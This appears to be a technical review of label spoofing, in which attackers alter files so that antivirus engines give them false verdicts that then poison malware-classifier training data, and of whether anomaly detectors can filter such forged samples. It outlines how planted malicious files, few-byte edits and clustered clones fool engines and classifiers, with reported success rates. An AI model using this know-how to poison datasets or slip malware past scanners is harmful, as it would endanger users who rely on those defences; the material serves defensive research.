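# Anomaly detection as a defence against forged labels in training data

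## How antivirus verdicts become training labels, and how they can be forged

Anomaly detection is the search for items in a collection that do not fit with the rest. One of its uses in machine learning is cleaning training data. Engineers run a detector over the labelled examples a model will learn from, inspect the ones that stand out, and delete or relabel them before training.

A malware classifier is a model that estimates, from a description of a program, whether the program is malicious or benign. Training one requires many thousands of programs whose status is already known, and hardly anyone can pay analysts to examine them all. Most builders therefore take their labels from antivirus products, so a person who can mislead those products can plant false labels without tampering with the training set directly. Whether an anomaly detector can later find the planted samples depends on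 how they differ from genuine ones, which in turn depends on how the false labels were produced.

### From an uploaded file to a training label

Dataset builders take benign examples from sources that screen what they distribute. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) names the Google Play Store for Android apps and Chocolatey, a moderated repository of software packages, for Windows programs. Malicious examples usually come from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file and have it scanned by dozens of antivirus engines (the scanning components of antivirus products). *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 76 engines from 72 vendors. VirusTotal's report gives a category for each engine, such as "malicious", "undetected" or "timeout", and the name of the suspected malware if the engine flagged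 the file.

VirusTotal keeps the uploaded files. Privileged users and subscribers to its data feeds can later retrieve the files and their scan reports (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Weaponizing Ground Truth*), so a stranger's upload can end up in somebody's training set.

Antivirus engines disagree, so a dataset builder needs a rule for turning some seventy verdicts into one label. The usual rule is to label a file malicious when enough engines flag it, but the threshold varies. Yang and colleagues give about ten as common practice. Lan and colleagues cite earlier research in which false detections became much rarer once more than five engines flagged a file, but they required more than 20 when they wanted to be sure that a file was known malware.

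Labels derived from antivirus verdicts are common. EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs that researchers have used to train or test several well-known classifiers, takes its labels from VirusTotal results. SOREL-20M, another large Windows dataset, bases its labels on several security sources, including vendors' detections. In BODMAS, a third Windows dataset, most of the labels that assign malware to a family come from several vendors' verdicts, while the Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge relies on one vendor's.

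Antivirus engines often base a verdict on a signature, a stored mark of malware the vendor has seen before, which is much smaller than the program itself. Signatures give engines much of their speed. *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues, 2017) describes the main types. A byte-pattern signature is one or more fixed sequences of bytes, possibly with gaps between them. The engine flags any file that contains them. A hash signature is a short checksum of a whole file or one part of it. It matches only identical content, so the vendor needs a new one if that content changes even slightly. Engines also compare files by similarity and watch how programs behave, but signatures remain in use because they take little computation and rarely flag ordinary software by mistake.

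Wressnegger and colleagues found that the byte patterns in antivirus signatures often match embedded resources, compressed data or the table of outside functions that a program calls, rather than the harmful instructions themselves. If the engine ignores what surrounds the match, the same bytes trigger the same alarm in a harmless file, so a malware verdict may show only that a file contains a listed pattern. In their study of four commercial products, simple combinations of byte patterns could approximate an average of 38% of the signatures the researchers derived.

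### Poisoning, and how researchers measure it

Poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. In a bulk attack, which the papers call a denial-of-service or availability attack, the attacker tries to lower the classifier's overall accuracy until it is unusable. A targeted attack, or integrity attack in the papers' terms, aims to make the model misclassify one chosen program while working normally on everything else. Targeted attacks are harder to notice because the usual accuracy tests still give normal results.

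Lan and colleagues write both aims as one optimisation problem with a problem inside it. Let D_train be the genuine training set and D the samples that the attacker adds. The victim, who knows nothing of the attack, trains as usual:

f* = the classifier f with the smallest training error on D_train ∪ D

The attacker chooses D so that f* makes the largest possible error on some test data. The attack is a bulk attack if those data are the whole test set, and a targeted attack if they are a single program.

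The inner line is an ordinary training run, which the attacker can influence only through D. For a targeted attack, D typically consists of clones, which are slightly varied copies of the targeted program that carry the wrong label. A feature extractor turns each file into the list of numbers a classifier reads. These numbers give the file a position in a feature space, where similar files are close together. The clones are therefore close to the target, and the model learns to treat files in that region as malicious, or as benign if the target is malware that the attacker wants to go undetected.

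Researchers also classify poisoning attacks by what the attacker can change. A clean-label attack alters the features of training samples but not their labels, a label-flip attack alters only the labels, and a dirty-label attack alters both.

A malware classifier gives each program a score, and its operator sets the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malware the classifier then detects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign programs it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so researchers often measure the damage from forged labels by fixing the FPR and reporting the resulting TPR. An FPR of 1% means 100 false alarms for every 10,000 benign programs, and 0.1% means ten, so results at 0.1% matter more to anyone who scans software in large quantities.

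Targeted attacks are also measured by attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the model misclassifies the targeted sample. The two main studies of forged antivirus labels count trials differently. Lan and colleagues repeat the training on ten random splits of the data with one target app, whereas Yang and colleagues take the share of up to 60 target programs that the retrained model gets wrong. An ASR of 90% therefore means that the attack worked for one app on nine of the ten splits in the first study, but on 90% of the different target programs in the second.

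A natural defence is to filter the training data with an anomaly detector, deleting or relabelling suspicious samples before training the model. The filter has access only to the features and labels. It can catch a poisoned sample if the sample's features are unusual, or if its label is unusual for those features, and a careful attacker will try to avoid both.

### Getting the engines to supply the false label

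Label spoofing means altering a file so that an outside labeller, such as a set of antivirus engines, gives it a false label. A forged label is a false training label produced this way rather than by accident. Lan and colleagues introduced the term "label spoofing" in March 2025, along with AndroVenom, an attack on Android malware classifiers. The journal version of their paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in March 2026.

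An attacker plants a recognisable piece of malware in a benign app, where it does nothing when the app runs. Once the altered app is on VirusTotal, the antivirus engines flag it. A dataset builder then downloads the app with its verdicts and labels it as malware, and a classifier learns from the false label.

Label spoofing doesn't exactly fit any of the three kinds of poisoning. It produces a false label, whereas a clean-label attack leaves the label correct. In a label flip, the attacker changes the label and leaves the sample alone, but a spoofer changes the sample and has no access to the label. Dirty-label poisoning is the closest match because both the sample and the label end up altered, but it too assumes that the attacker can set labels at will. A spoofer has to make someone else's scanner produce the false label, and may fail.

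If the planted piece sits in a part of the file that the feature extractor skips, the builder receives a sample with its original features and a wrong label, as after a label flip. Defences against mislabelled data are therefore worth trying, even though the attacker never flipped a label directly.

Whether the label is "false" is debatable, as Lan and colleagues concede. The engines correctly detect a known malicious item in the file, and an antivirus product that quarantines the file is arguably working as intended. The label becomes false when a builder takes "malicious" to describe the program, because the classifier is then trained to look for malice in code that has none.

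To test whether engines respond this way, Lan and colleagues collected 20,769 benign apps from 50 categories of the Google Play Store. They were able to take apart and rebuild 20,284 of them, and made a second version of each with one of ten small known-malicious files inside. The median app grew by about 1.4%. They uploaded only 160 of the altered apps to VirusTotal, picked at random, because each upload risks contaminating the data that other people collect. Engines flagged all 160, with an average of 13 of the 62 available engines, give or take two, flagging each app. AVClass, a tool that reconciles the different names engines use for the same malware, assigned each app to the family of the planted file, so an attacker can choose the family name as well as the verdict.

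In a much larger control test, the researchers uploaded all 20,284 apps that they had taken apart and rebuilt without planting anything, and no engine flagged any of them. Rebuilding breaks the developer's digital signature, which might have aroused suspicion by itself, but this result rules out that explanation for their apps. Likewise, in each of two individual cases, 22 of 62 engines flagged an app with a planted file and none flagged it without the file.

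Thirteen engines are enough for a dataset builder who uses a threshold of five or ten, but not for one who uses 20, the threshold Lan and colleagues set for known malware when they chose the files to plant. With a spread of two, few of the 160 samples can have reached 20. The two single cases did, so the outcome probably depends on the planted file. Raising the threshold would keep out many of these samples, but it would also exclude genuine malware that only a few engines detect so far.

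Because of the limit on uploads, Lan and colleagues also tested the altered apps offline, on emulated phones with commercial Android antivirus products. Nine of the 14 products still gave real-time protection without an internet connection. The researchers could install 19,067 of the altered apps, and each was flagged by at least one of the nine products. They report an average detection rate of 2%, but one product in nine would already be 11%, so the figure probably means two products per app. Either way, agreement was far weaker than on VirusTotal, which they attribute to the smaller signature sets on phones and to the remote look-ups they had switched off. In one case, three offline products flagged an app that the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal had let pass, so even a single vendor's verdict can depend on where its scanner runs.

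The control test's clean result does not hold for every app and signing method. Meng and colleagues stripped or replaced the digital signatures of some 7,100 Android apps that no engine had flagged, and 20.1% of them then drew an alarm from at least one engine. Elsewhere they give 93.9% for what seems to be the same group of apps, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a single engine, Trustlook, accounted for 65.3% of the new alarms and another, K7GW, for 27.7%. When they signed apps with a publicly available key, most of the new alarms carried a label that referred to the key. One or two oversensitive engines are not enough to put a file over a threshold of ten, or even five, so these results do not undermine Lan and colleagues' explanation for their 13 detections.

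Meng and colleagues also provide some independent support for it. They merged malicious apps with harmless ones and checked whether engines kept the malware label. AVG did so 84.8% of the time, Avast 84.6% and Kaspersky 83.0%. These engines usually label an app as malware if part of it is malicious, however much harmless code surrounds that part. Others missed the malware more often. Alibaba's engine at first missed 92.1% of the malware that had harmless code merged into it, but only 3.4% on a later rescan. A label can therefore depend on when the dataset builder downloads the report.

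### Forging labels in both directions

AndroVenom can only make benign programs look malicious. Bi-Iocane, which Yang and colleagues presented in September 2026, can also make malware look benign, and it works on Windows programs. It exploits the difference between an antivirus verdict, which may depend on a few bytes, and a classifier's prediction, which is based on the whole file. Changing those few bytes in malware can stop the antivirus engine from detecting it, and copying such bytes into a benign program can trigger a detection. In both cases the classifier's representation of the file hardly changes. Unlike AndroVenom, Bi-Iocane doesn't need a part of the file that feature extractors skip.

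Yang and colleagues ran 13 antivirus engines on their own machines and measured the label reversal rate, the share of files they tried for which they could reverse the verdict.

Attempts to change a verdict from malware to benign succeeded 90.96% of the time on average across the 13 engines, ranging from 82.75% for Microsoft Defender to 99.26% for Vba32. The changes amounted to about nine bytes in every million. In the other direction, the average was 85.96%, but this covers only ten engines, because the researchers found no fragment that worked for ESET, FProtect and Avira. Counting those three as zero lowers the average to about 66%. Among the other ten, attempts succeeded almost every time against ClamAV, Microsoft Defender, Avast and AVG, but little more than half the time against Kaspersky and Vba32. Yang and colleagues suspect that Kaspersky and Vba32 depend more on context or on several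 patterns together, which is desirable in an engine whose verdicts will serve as labels.

In a test with combined verdicts, a file counted as benign only if all 13 engines passed it and as malicious if any one of them flagged it. This rule makes disguising malware hard, since the forgery fails if even one engine still flags the file. Getting benign software labelled malicious is much easier than it would be in practice, because fooling one engine is enough, whereas someone building a training set with VirusTotal would require five or ten detections.

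Yang and colleagues submitted 30 benign and 30 malicious programs to VirusTotal, each before and after alteration. The benign programs went from no detections to an average of 25.90, about twice what Lan and colleagues had measured and above even a threshold of 20, so a stricter threshold alone would not solve the problem. The malicious programs fell from an average of 52.40 detections to 29.43, which still makes them malicious by any usual rule. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a complete reversal. They estimate that targeting all 70 or so engines in the same way would still change only a tiny part of each file, but nobody has shown that it can be done. Forging a malicious label on a large aggregator is therefore a demonstrated risk, while forging a benign one there remains a possibility, though it works against smaller sets of engines.

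### Was AndroVenom the first?

Lan and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to identify and analyse attempts to make antivirus engines flag legitimate files, but this claim is too broad to be correct.

The antivirus industry had known for years that false verdicts spread easily. In an experiment that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab made public in January 2010, VirusTotal received ten harmless files and was told that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous, according to Reuters. These companies had copied Kaspersky's verdict, since nobody had altered the files to fool a scanner. The chief executive of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar trial with clean files that his company had slightly modified. Seven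 products flagged them at once, and half of the products did so a week later. If engines copy from one another, thirteen verdicts are weaker evidence than thirteen independent ones, and a threshold on the number of verdicts offers less protection than it appears to.

A much closer precedent is a real attack from March 2013. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) describes how Microsoft's automated systems "were poisoned" on 6 March, when somebody fed them hundreds of clean files containing fragments of detection patterns from Microsoft and other vendors. The next day, the company's antivirus systems wrongly identified three legitimate programs, including an installer for a Brother printer, as malware. The error affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected it within eight hours.

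Batchelder and Jia (2013) report in their conference slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, that the unknown sender had passed about 300 such files through VirusTotal, where many vendors flagged them and shared them onward. About 2,000 specially built junk files followed from late April. Microsoft's automated system had generated a new signature from the clean part of an altered file, and the signature then matched the untouched original. This is very nearly a targeted attack by means of clones, in which an altered copy gets a malicious verdict, an automated system generalises from it, and the genuine program is flagged as a result. Microsoft's system wrote signatures instead of training a statistical classifier, but the route through VirusTotal and the planted fragments are the same.

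It is disputed who was behind such attacks. In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab had accused it of tricking rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging good files for more than ten years. They said that engineers injected bad code into common software and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal. Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that it had itself been among the victims in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. The culprit's identity does not affect the question of priority, because Microsoft, AVG, Avast and Kaspersky all reported attempts of this sort, and leading vendors were meeting in Berlin to discuss them by October 2013.

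In 2017, before AndroVenom, Wressnegger and colleagues described "malicious markers", signatures that an attacker implants in harmless data to raise false alarms. They mention a case from 2014 in which the signature of an old virus turned up in the Bitcoin blockchain and Microsoft's scanner removed the file. In their own demonstrations, they made a scanner delete emails, remove browser cookies and cover up the traces of password guessing. None of these attacks involved training labels. They also found that, of the signatures simple enough to use this way, only 8% matched patterns that more than one of their four products detected. An attacker who wants to block a file on one computer needs to fool only the scanner installed there, but a label spoofer needs many engines to flag the same file. This may be why AndroVenom plants entire files that dozens of engines already detect.

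Only AndroVenom's target remains new. Lan and colleagues attack classifiers that other people train on antivirus verdicts, and measure how the forged labels affect the trained models. They do not consider how the antivirus engines themselves learn. Yang and colleagues credit them with moving the poisoning of malware classifiers upstream to the labelling stage, which is accurate but narrower than what Lan and colleagues claim.

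Neither team followed a forged sample into a dataset that somebody else had built. Lan and colleagues simulated the poisoning with samples they labelled themselves, and Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the victim collects the attacker's files. The best evidence for this step comes from Batchelder and Jia, who report that in August 2013 two of the doctored files turned up in the test set of AV-Test, an independent laboratory that rates antivirus products. The files had reached the laboratory through vendors and aggregators. The laboratory curated its samples but ultimately trusted the vendors who supplied them.

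## What the feature extractor keeps and what it discards

Neither the classifier nor the filter receives anything the feature extractor discards. Lan and colleagues relied on this when they hid AndroVenom's planted file in a part of the app that three well-known extractors do not read.

### What three Android extractors read

Developers distribute Android apps as APK files, which are compressed archives. *Android App Feature Extraction* (Torka and Albayrak, 2024) describes their contents. The manifest gives the app's name, the permissions it requests and its entry points. The compiled code is in a file called classes.dex, and the developer's digital signature is in its own folder. Images, sounds, icons and screen layouts are in a folder called res, and other material, such as licence texts, is in one called assets. AndroVenom normally puts its planted file in res, although Lan and colleagues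 used assets in one test case.

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) reads only an app's manifest and code, and extracts eight sets of text strings from them. Four come from the manifest: the hardware the app asks for, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the system messages it listens for. The other four come from the code: calls to restricted functions of the Android system (API calls), the permissions those calls actually use, API calls that are common in malware, and network addresses.

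Every distinct string in the collection becomes one feature, with the value 1 if an app contains the string and 0 if it does not. The number of features therefore depends on the collection. Arp and colleagues had about 545,000 and Lan and colleagues 732,800. *DeepTrust* (2025) gives 1,461,078 for the training data of a recent competition, and *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) counted three million in a set of newer apps. Nearly all features are 0 for any one app. The original Drebin classifier adds up the learned weights of the strings present in an app and compares the total with a threshold. An extra picture in the res folder adds no string to any of the eight sets, so the total stays the same.

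MaMaDroid describes the order in which an app makes its API calls. Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues (2017), in *MaMaDroid*, start by deriving a call graph from the code, a map of which function can call which. They follow every path through the graph and replace each call with the name of a broader group. The call getMessage(), for instance, becomes "java.lang" if they group calls by package, or just "java" if they group them by family, the coarsest level. They then count how often a call from one group follows a call from another. If O_jk is the number of times group k follows group j, the feature is the transition probability

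P_jk = O_jk / (sum of O_ji over all groups i)

Suppose calls from the "android" family lead to "java" 300 times, to "android" 600 times and to the developer's own functions 100 times. The three features are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The probabilities for each starting group add up to 1, and groups that never occur get zeros. Grouping calls into 11 families gives 121 features, and grouping them into 340 packages gives 115,600. Adding a resource file doesn't change any of the counts, because it contributes no calls to the graph.

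MalScan also begins with the call graph, but measures how central certain functions are in it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *MalScan*, treat the graph like a social network in which functions are people and calls are acquaintances. They compute a centrality value for each of 21,986 API calls that earlier research had listed as security-sensitive. The simplest measure is degree centrality:

C(v) = (number of functions connected to v) / (N − 1)

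Here N is the number of functions in the graph. An API call connected to three functions in a graph of 5,001 has a degree centrality of 0.0006. Other measures also use the number of steps between the call and the rest of the graph. In a later paper also called *MalScan*, Wu, Suo and colleagues (2025) cut the list to 426 API calls and used seven centrality measures. They still compute everything from the call graph, which leaves out files in res because they are not functions.

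Rebuilding an app also replaces the developer's signature, which none of the three extractors reads. Lan and colleagues state that the output of all three stays the same. They give no before-and-after figures, but the result follows from how the extractors work, as long as the rebuilding tool doesn't change the manifest or the code.

### Identical features give identical scores

Let f now stand for the feature extractor, x for the original file and x' for the altered one. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) describes Drebin in the same way, as a function from app files to vectors of zeros and ones. Then:

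if f(x') = f(x), then s(f(x')) = s(f(x)) for every score s

The score s can be a classifier's output, the distance to the nearest other sample or an estimate of how crowded that part of the feature space is. A more sophisticated detector doesn't help, because it would still receive the same numbers for both files. Further processing doesn't help either. Lan and colleagues compressed the 732,800 Drebin features to 24,000 before passing them to a neural network, but two identical vectors would still be identical after compression.

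In their bulk attack, the forged samples replaced the originals, so the poisoned training set had exactly the same feature vectors as the clean one and differed only in some labels. A detector that never uses labels must produce the same result on both sets. Since the researchers picked the apps at random from the benign ones, such a detector should flag forged samples about as often as benign apps in general. If it deletes 5% of the benign apps for having unusual features, it will also delete about 5% of the forged samples, which is no better than chance.

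A real attacker would more likely add altered copies to a collection that may already contain the originals. If it does, the builder would have pairs of identical vectors with opposite labels, which a simple search for duplicates can find.

The argument applies only to scores computed from features alone. A score computed from both the features and the label can change when the label changes. Detectors fitted to each class separately produce scores of this kind, since they use the label to decide which samples to compare. If the extractor misses an alteration, the conflict between features and label is the only evidence left in the training data.

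### Unusual features and unlikely labels

*MCODE* (2015) uses probability to distinguish an unusual sample from an unlikely label. An unconditional detector looks for samples whose features v and label y have a low joint probability P(y, v), meaning that the combination is rare. A conditional detector looks for a low P(y | v), meaning that the label is unlikely given the features. In the paper's example, a patient has a rare disease and the diagnosis is correct for the symptoms, but an unconditional detector flags the case because the disease is rare.

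Conditional anomaly detection, which looks for unlikely class labels, is closely related to mislabelling detection. According to *Conditional anomaly detection with soft harmonic functions* (2026), the main difference is that mislabelling detection decides which examples to remove to train a better classifier, whereas conditional anomaly detection ranks examples by how anomalous they are. A filter for training data has to decide whether to remove each example.

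An invented example shows why the distinction matters for forged labels. Suppose an extractor records five features: permission to use the internet, permission to use the camera, permission to send text messages, a call that reads the phone's identity number, and the address of a certain advertising network. A training set of 1,000 apps contains 40 photo apps with the vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 1), all benign. An attacker plants a file in the res folder of one of them, and its label changes to malware. The set also contains a harmless app with a unique vector, (0, 1, 1, 1, 0).

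| | Forged photo app | Odd harmless app |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) |
| Label | malware | benign |
| Share of all apps with these features, P(v) | 4% | 0.1% |
| Share of all apps with these features and this label, P(y, v) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of apps with these features that have this label, P(y \| v) | 2.5% | 100% |

A detector that uses only the features would flag the harmless app and pass the forged one. The joint probability of the features and label can't separate the two apps because it is the same for both. Only the conditional probability of the label given the features would flag the forged app.

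Even this measure has weaknesses. The 100% for the harmless app comes from a single example, so it provides little evidence. Exact matches are also much rarer with 732,800 features than with five, so a practical detector has to count similar vectors instead, and its result depends on how it defines similarity.

An unlikely label doesn't prove forgery either. Genuine malware can keep its harmful part where the extractor doesn't read. *DroidSieve* (Suarez-Tangil, Dash and colleagues, 2017) mentions GingerMaster, a malware family that hid scripts among an app's resources by giving them picture file names. If the rest of such an app looks ordinary to the extractor, its correct malware label conflicts with its features just as a forged label would. A filter that deletes samples with forged labels may then delete the genuine malware too.

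### Where the clones lie

The forged samples in a bulk attack keep their features and are scattered among the benign apps, whereas the clones in a targeted attack cluster around one point. Lan and colleagues targeted the TikTok app and generated 5 to 1,000 clones of it. For Drebin, each clone had all of TikTok's features plus a different extra one. For MaMaDroid, each clone had a different transition probability raised by 0.1. They describe the MalScan clones in the same words, but MalScan has no transition probabilities, so they presumably raised a centrality value. They do not explain why they varied the clones, but identical copies would be easy to remove as duplicates.

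In the five-feature example, a target at (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) could have clones at (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). Each clone differs from the target in one feature and from the other clone in two, so its straight-line distance is 1 from the target and √2, or about 1.41, from the other clone. For MaMaDroid the corresponding distances are 0.1 and about 0.14.

This arrangement weakens the one piece of evidence that a bulk attack leaves. A single forged sample among 39 benign apps has an unlikely label, but clones all have the same label, so each makes the others' labels look more plausible. This helps the attacker more when fewer genuine apps lie nearby. Two clones would hardly matter among 40 similar photo apps, but five could be a majority around an app that resembles few others.

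Lan and colleagues generated these clones as feature vectors. They describe how an attacker could vary a real app by adding API calls that never run, but they did not build such apps for this experiment. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) explains that an easy change to a vector may not correspond to any feasible change to an app, a difficulty known as the inverse feature-mapping problem. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) adds that changes to a real app can bring side-effect features, which the attacker did not intend but could not avoid.

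For Drebin, the shortcut probably makes little difference. Adding one API call can set more than one feature, because Drebin also infers which permissions an app uses from its restricted API calls. A real clone might therefore differ from its target in a few features instead of one, which is still very close in a space of 732,800 features.

The MaMaDroid clones are harder to accept, because no app could produce them as described. The probabilities for each starting group must add up to 1, or to 0 if the group never occurs. Raising a single value by 0.1 makes the total 1.1 or 0.1, and Lan and colleagues do not mention adjusting the others. In the earlier example with 1,000 transitions, raising the probability of "java" from 0.3 to 0.4 would take about 167 extra transitions to "java", since 467/1,167 is 0.4, and would lower every other probability in the row by about a seventh. Onwuzurike and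 colleagues argue that inserting useless calls barely changes the probabilities, which also suggests that a shift of 0.1 would take considerable work.

For MalScan, an increase of 0.1 may be very large. Wu, Li and colleagues found that the degree centrality of one common API call, which checks the network connection, averaged about 0.0005 in 500 benign apps and 0.0015 in 500 malicious ones. In a graph of 11,240 functions, a size they mention, raising a function's degree centrality by 0.1 would take more than 1,100 new connections. Lan and colleagues do not say which centrality measure they used, and the increase would be less extreme for measures that typically have larger values.

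The MaMaDroid and MalScan experiments therefore show how wrongly labelled points near a target affect a model, but not that an attacker could create files at those points. The experiments do not necessarily exaggerate the threat, because a real attacker could use a change smaller than 0.1, which would put the clones even closer to the target.

### Small changes instead of hidden ones

Yang and colleagues object that AndroVenom depends on a known blind spot in the victim's feature extractor. If the extractor reads the res folder, f(x') no longer equals f(x), and the altered file may stand out. Lan and colleagues anticipate this when they suggest adding resource files to the features, but they also write that none of the prominent Android classifiers analyses the res folder.

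DroidSieve (Suarez-Tangil et al., 2017) is a counterexample because it extracts features from an app's resources as well as its code. It checks whether each file's extension matches its contents, looks for other apps and native code (code compiled for the phone's processor) hidden inside, and records details of the signing certificate. One of the ten files that AndroVenom can plant is a small native library, which these checks would probably detect. The new certificate could also change some features, such as the length of the signer's name, though a changed feature does not always look suspicious. Lan and colleagues chose file types that are common in benign apps, and DroidSieve's test for mismatched extensions would not flag a planted file whose extension was correct.

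Bi-Iocane relies instead on changes so small that the features hardly move, whichever parts of the file the extractor reads. The equality f(x') = f(x) becomes an approximation, and the earlier argument becomes an approximation too. If a score s changes by at most L for each unit of distance in feature space, then

|s(f(x')) − s(f(x))| ≤ L × (distance between f(x') and f(x))

A small shift in the features can then cause only a small shift in the score. This holds for extractors that summarise large parts of a file, but not for all extractors. For example, changing one byte of a file completely changes a checksum of the whole file.

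Yang and colleagues explain the effect for two common detector designs. In a detector based on statistics of the file, such as how often each byte value occurs, a few altered bytes change only a few counts. In a neural network that reads raw bytes, the altered bytes affect only a few input positions, and later layers reduce the difference. They offer little direct evidence for this explanation. They plotted 30 malicious programs before and after alteration in two feature spaces, and the two groups largely overlapped. The plots cover only malware made to look benign, and a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other directions.

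The indirect evidence is broader. If altering a program changed its features greatly, training a model on altered copies should have little effect on how the model classifies the original. Yang and colleagues tested eight detectors from six feature families on 60 target programs, half malicious and half benign. They combined the labels from 13 antivirus engines and added either 5 or 100 forged samples per target. The forged samples were real files, unlike AndroVenom's clones.

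| Feature family | Detector | Attack success, 5 samples per target | Attack success, 100 samples per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the file | EMBER-style | 76.67% | 93.33% |
| Raw bytes | MalConv | 50.00% | 88.33% |
| Raw bytes | MalConv2 | 48.33% | 86.67% |
| Structure of the Windows file format | PE-Miner | 38.33% | 90.00% |
| Sequence of processor instructions | OpcodeTransformer | 80.00% | 100.00% |
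| Graph of the program | MalGraph | 48.33% | 90.00% |
| File converted to an image | IMCFN | 85.00% | 100.00% |
| File converted to an image | InceptionV3 | 23.33% | 88.33% |

With 100 forged samples per target, the average success rate was 92.08%, and no family resisted the attack. Yang and colleagues attacked all 60 targets at once, so forged samples made up 3.7% of the training data in total, although the paper describes the attack as poisoning 0.06% per target. They also ran two single-target tests, one with the WannaCry malware and one with a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software. At the highest setting, all eight detectors misclassified the target in both tests.

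The claim that features barely move is weaker for benign programs made to look malicious. Making one engine flag a benign program meant changing 0.13% of the file on average, over a hundred times as much as making it miss a malicious one. When the labels came from Microsoft Defender alone, the attack succeeded on 97.47% of the benign targets. With all 13 engines, the researchers had to combine fragments for several engines in one file, and success fell to 87.50%. For malicious targets it fell only from 98.36% to 96.66%. Yang and colleagues think the larger additions probably made the altered programs easier to distinguish from the originals. Altered programs may therefore be easier to filter out when an attacker has to fool many engines at once.

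All of these tests used Windows programs. Yang and colleagues did not test Android apps, so their results do not show how much such changes would alter the features that Drebin, MaMaDroid or MalScan extract.

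## Detectors that look for unusual samples

An anomaly detector scores each training sample by how unusual it is, and a filter deletes the highest-scoring samples. A label-blind detector compares a sample with the whole training set, while a class-wise detector compares it only with samples that have the same label. If an attacker relabels a benign app as malware without changing its features, only the class-wise score can change, because the app is now compared with malware.

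Any label-blind detector becomes class-wise if engineers fit it separately to the malware and the benign samples. Lan and colleagues tested AndroVenom only against a neighbour vote, which compares a sample's label with the labels of nearby samples. How other detectors would handle AndroVenom's forged labels can therefore only be inferred from their formulas.

### Distance from the class average

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, give the formulas of several common filters. The simplest uses the centroid of each class, which is the average of all samples with that label. If μ_y is the centroid of class y, a sample with features x and label y has the score

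s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖

where the double bars stand for straight-line distance. This score assumes that each class forms one roughly round cloud around its average.

The slab test measures deviations only along the line between the two centroids:

s(x, y) = |(μ_malware − μ_benign) · (x − μ_y)|

A deviation at right angles to that line scores zero, however large it is, on the assumption that only the direction separating the classes matters to the classifier.

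In an invented example with two features, the malware centroid is at (0, 0) and the benign centroid is at (4, 0). A benign app at (4, 1) has a forged malware label, and a genuine malware sample from a rare family is at (0, 6).

| | Forged sample at (4, 1) | Rare malware at (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to malware centroid | 4.1 | 6 |
| Slab score | 16 | 0 |

A filter based on centroid distance would delete the rare malware first, but one based on the slab test would delete the forged sample. Malware rarely forms a single round cluster (the collection Lan and colleagues used has 196 families), so the slab test looks better suited to forged labels. However, it would also flag genuine malware that resembles ordinary software, since that lies on the benign side.

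Centroid distance has a further weakness with Drebin's features, which are zeros and ones. If μ_i is the share of the class that contains string i, the squared distance works out as

‖x − μ‖² = ‖μ‖² + (sum of 1 − 2μ_i over all strings i in the app)

A string that hardly any sample in the class contains adds almost 1 to the score. The score is therefore largely a count of rare strings, and a big app gets a high score under either label.

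The forged samples also shift the malware centroid. If they make up 10% of the malware class and are drawn at random from the benign apps, it moves about a tenth of the way towards the benign centroid. In the example, this lowers the forged sample's slab score from 16 to about 13 and raises the rare malware's to 1.4, so the test would still separate them easily. A targeted attack with a few clones hardly moves the centroid.

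### Four scores that ignore the label

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the few directions that account for most of the data. If the columns of V are the k leading directions, the reconstruction error of a sample is

s(x) = ‖x − V Vᵀ x‖

The term V Vᵀ x is the best approximation of x that uses only those directions, so the score measures the approximation's error. Koh and colleagues used just enough directions to explain 95% of the data's total squared size. The method assumes that genuine samples lie close to a low-dimensional space and that poisoned ones lie farther from it.

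A still simpler score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour:

s(x) = distance from x to the k-th nearest sample

Koh and colleagues set k to 5. The detector relies on genuine samples having others like them and poisoned ones being isolated. Six AndroVenom clones of one app would be enough to defeat it, because each would be at a distance of √2 from the other five in Drebin's feature space, where unrelated apps usually differ in far more than two strings.

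A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around most of the training data. Its score is

s(x) = ρ − (sum over training samples i of α_i K(x_i, x))

K measures the similarity between two samples. With the usual Gaussian version, it is 1 for identical samples and close to 0 for distant ones. Training sets the weights α_i and the threshold ρ. A sample with a positive score lies outside the boundary. The engineer chooses ν, an upper limit on the share of training samples left outside, and so has to guess how common anomalies are.

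Clones raise each other's similarity sums, but no training sample can have a weight above 1/(νn), where n is the number of samples. With ν at 5% and 16,000 samples, the limit is 1/800, so five clones would protect each other very little, but several hundred would protect each other well.

An isolation forest takes a different approach and measures how easily random cuts separate a sample from the rest. Each tree starts with a small random subset of the data. It picks a feature and a cut-off value at random, divides the subset in two, and repeats this on each part until every sample is alone. The score is

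s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c)

where h(x) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate x and c is the number expected for a subset of that size. For the common choice of 256 samples per tree, c is about 10.2. A sample that takes four cuts scores 0.76, and one that takes 15 scores 0.36. The method assumes that anomalies are few and have unusual values.

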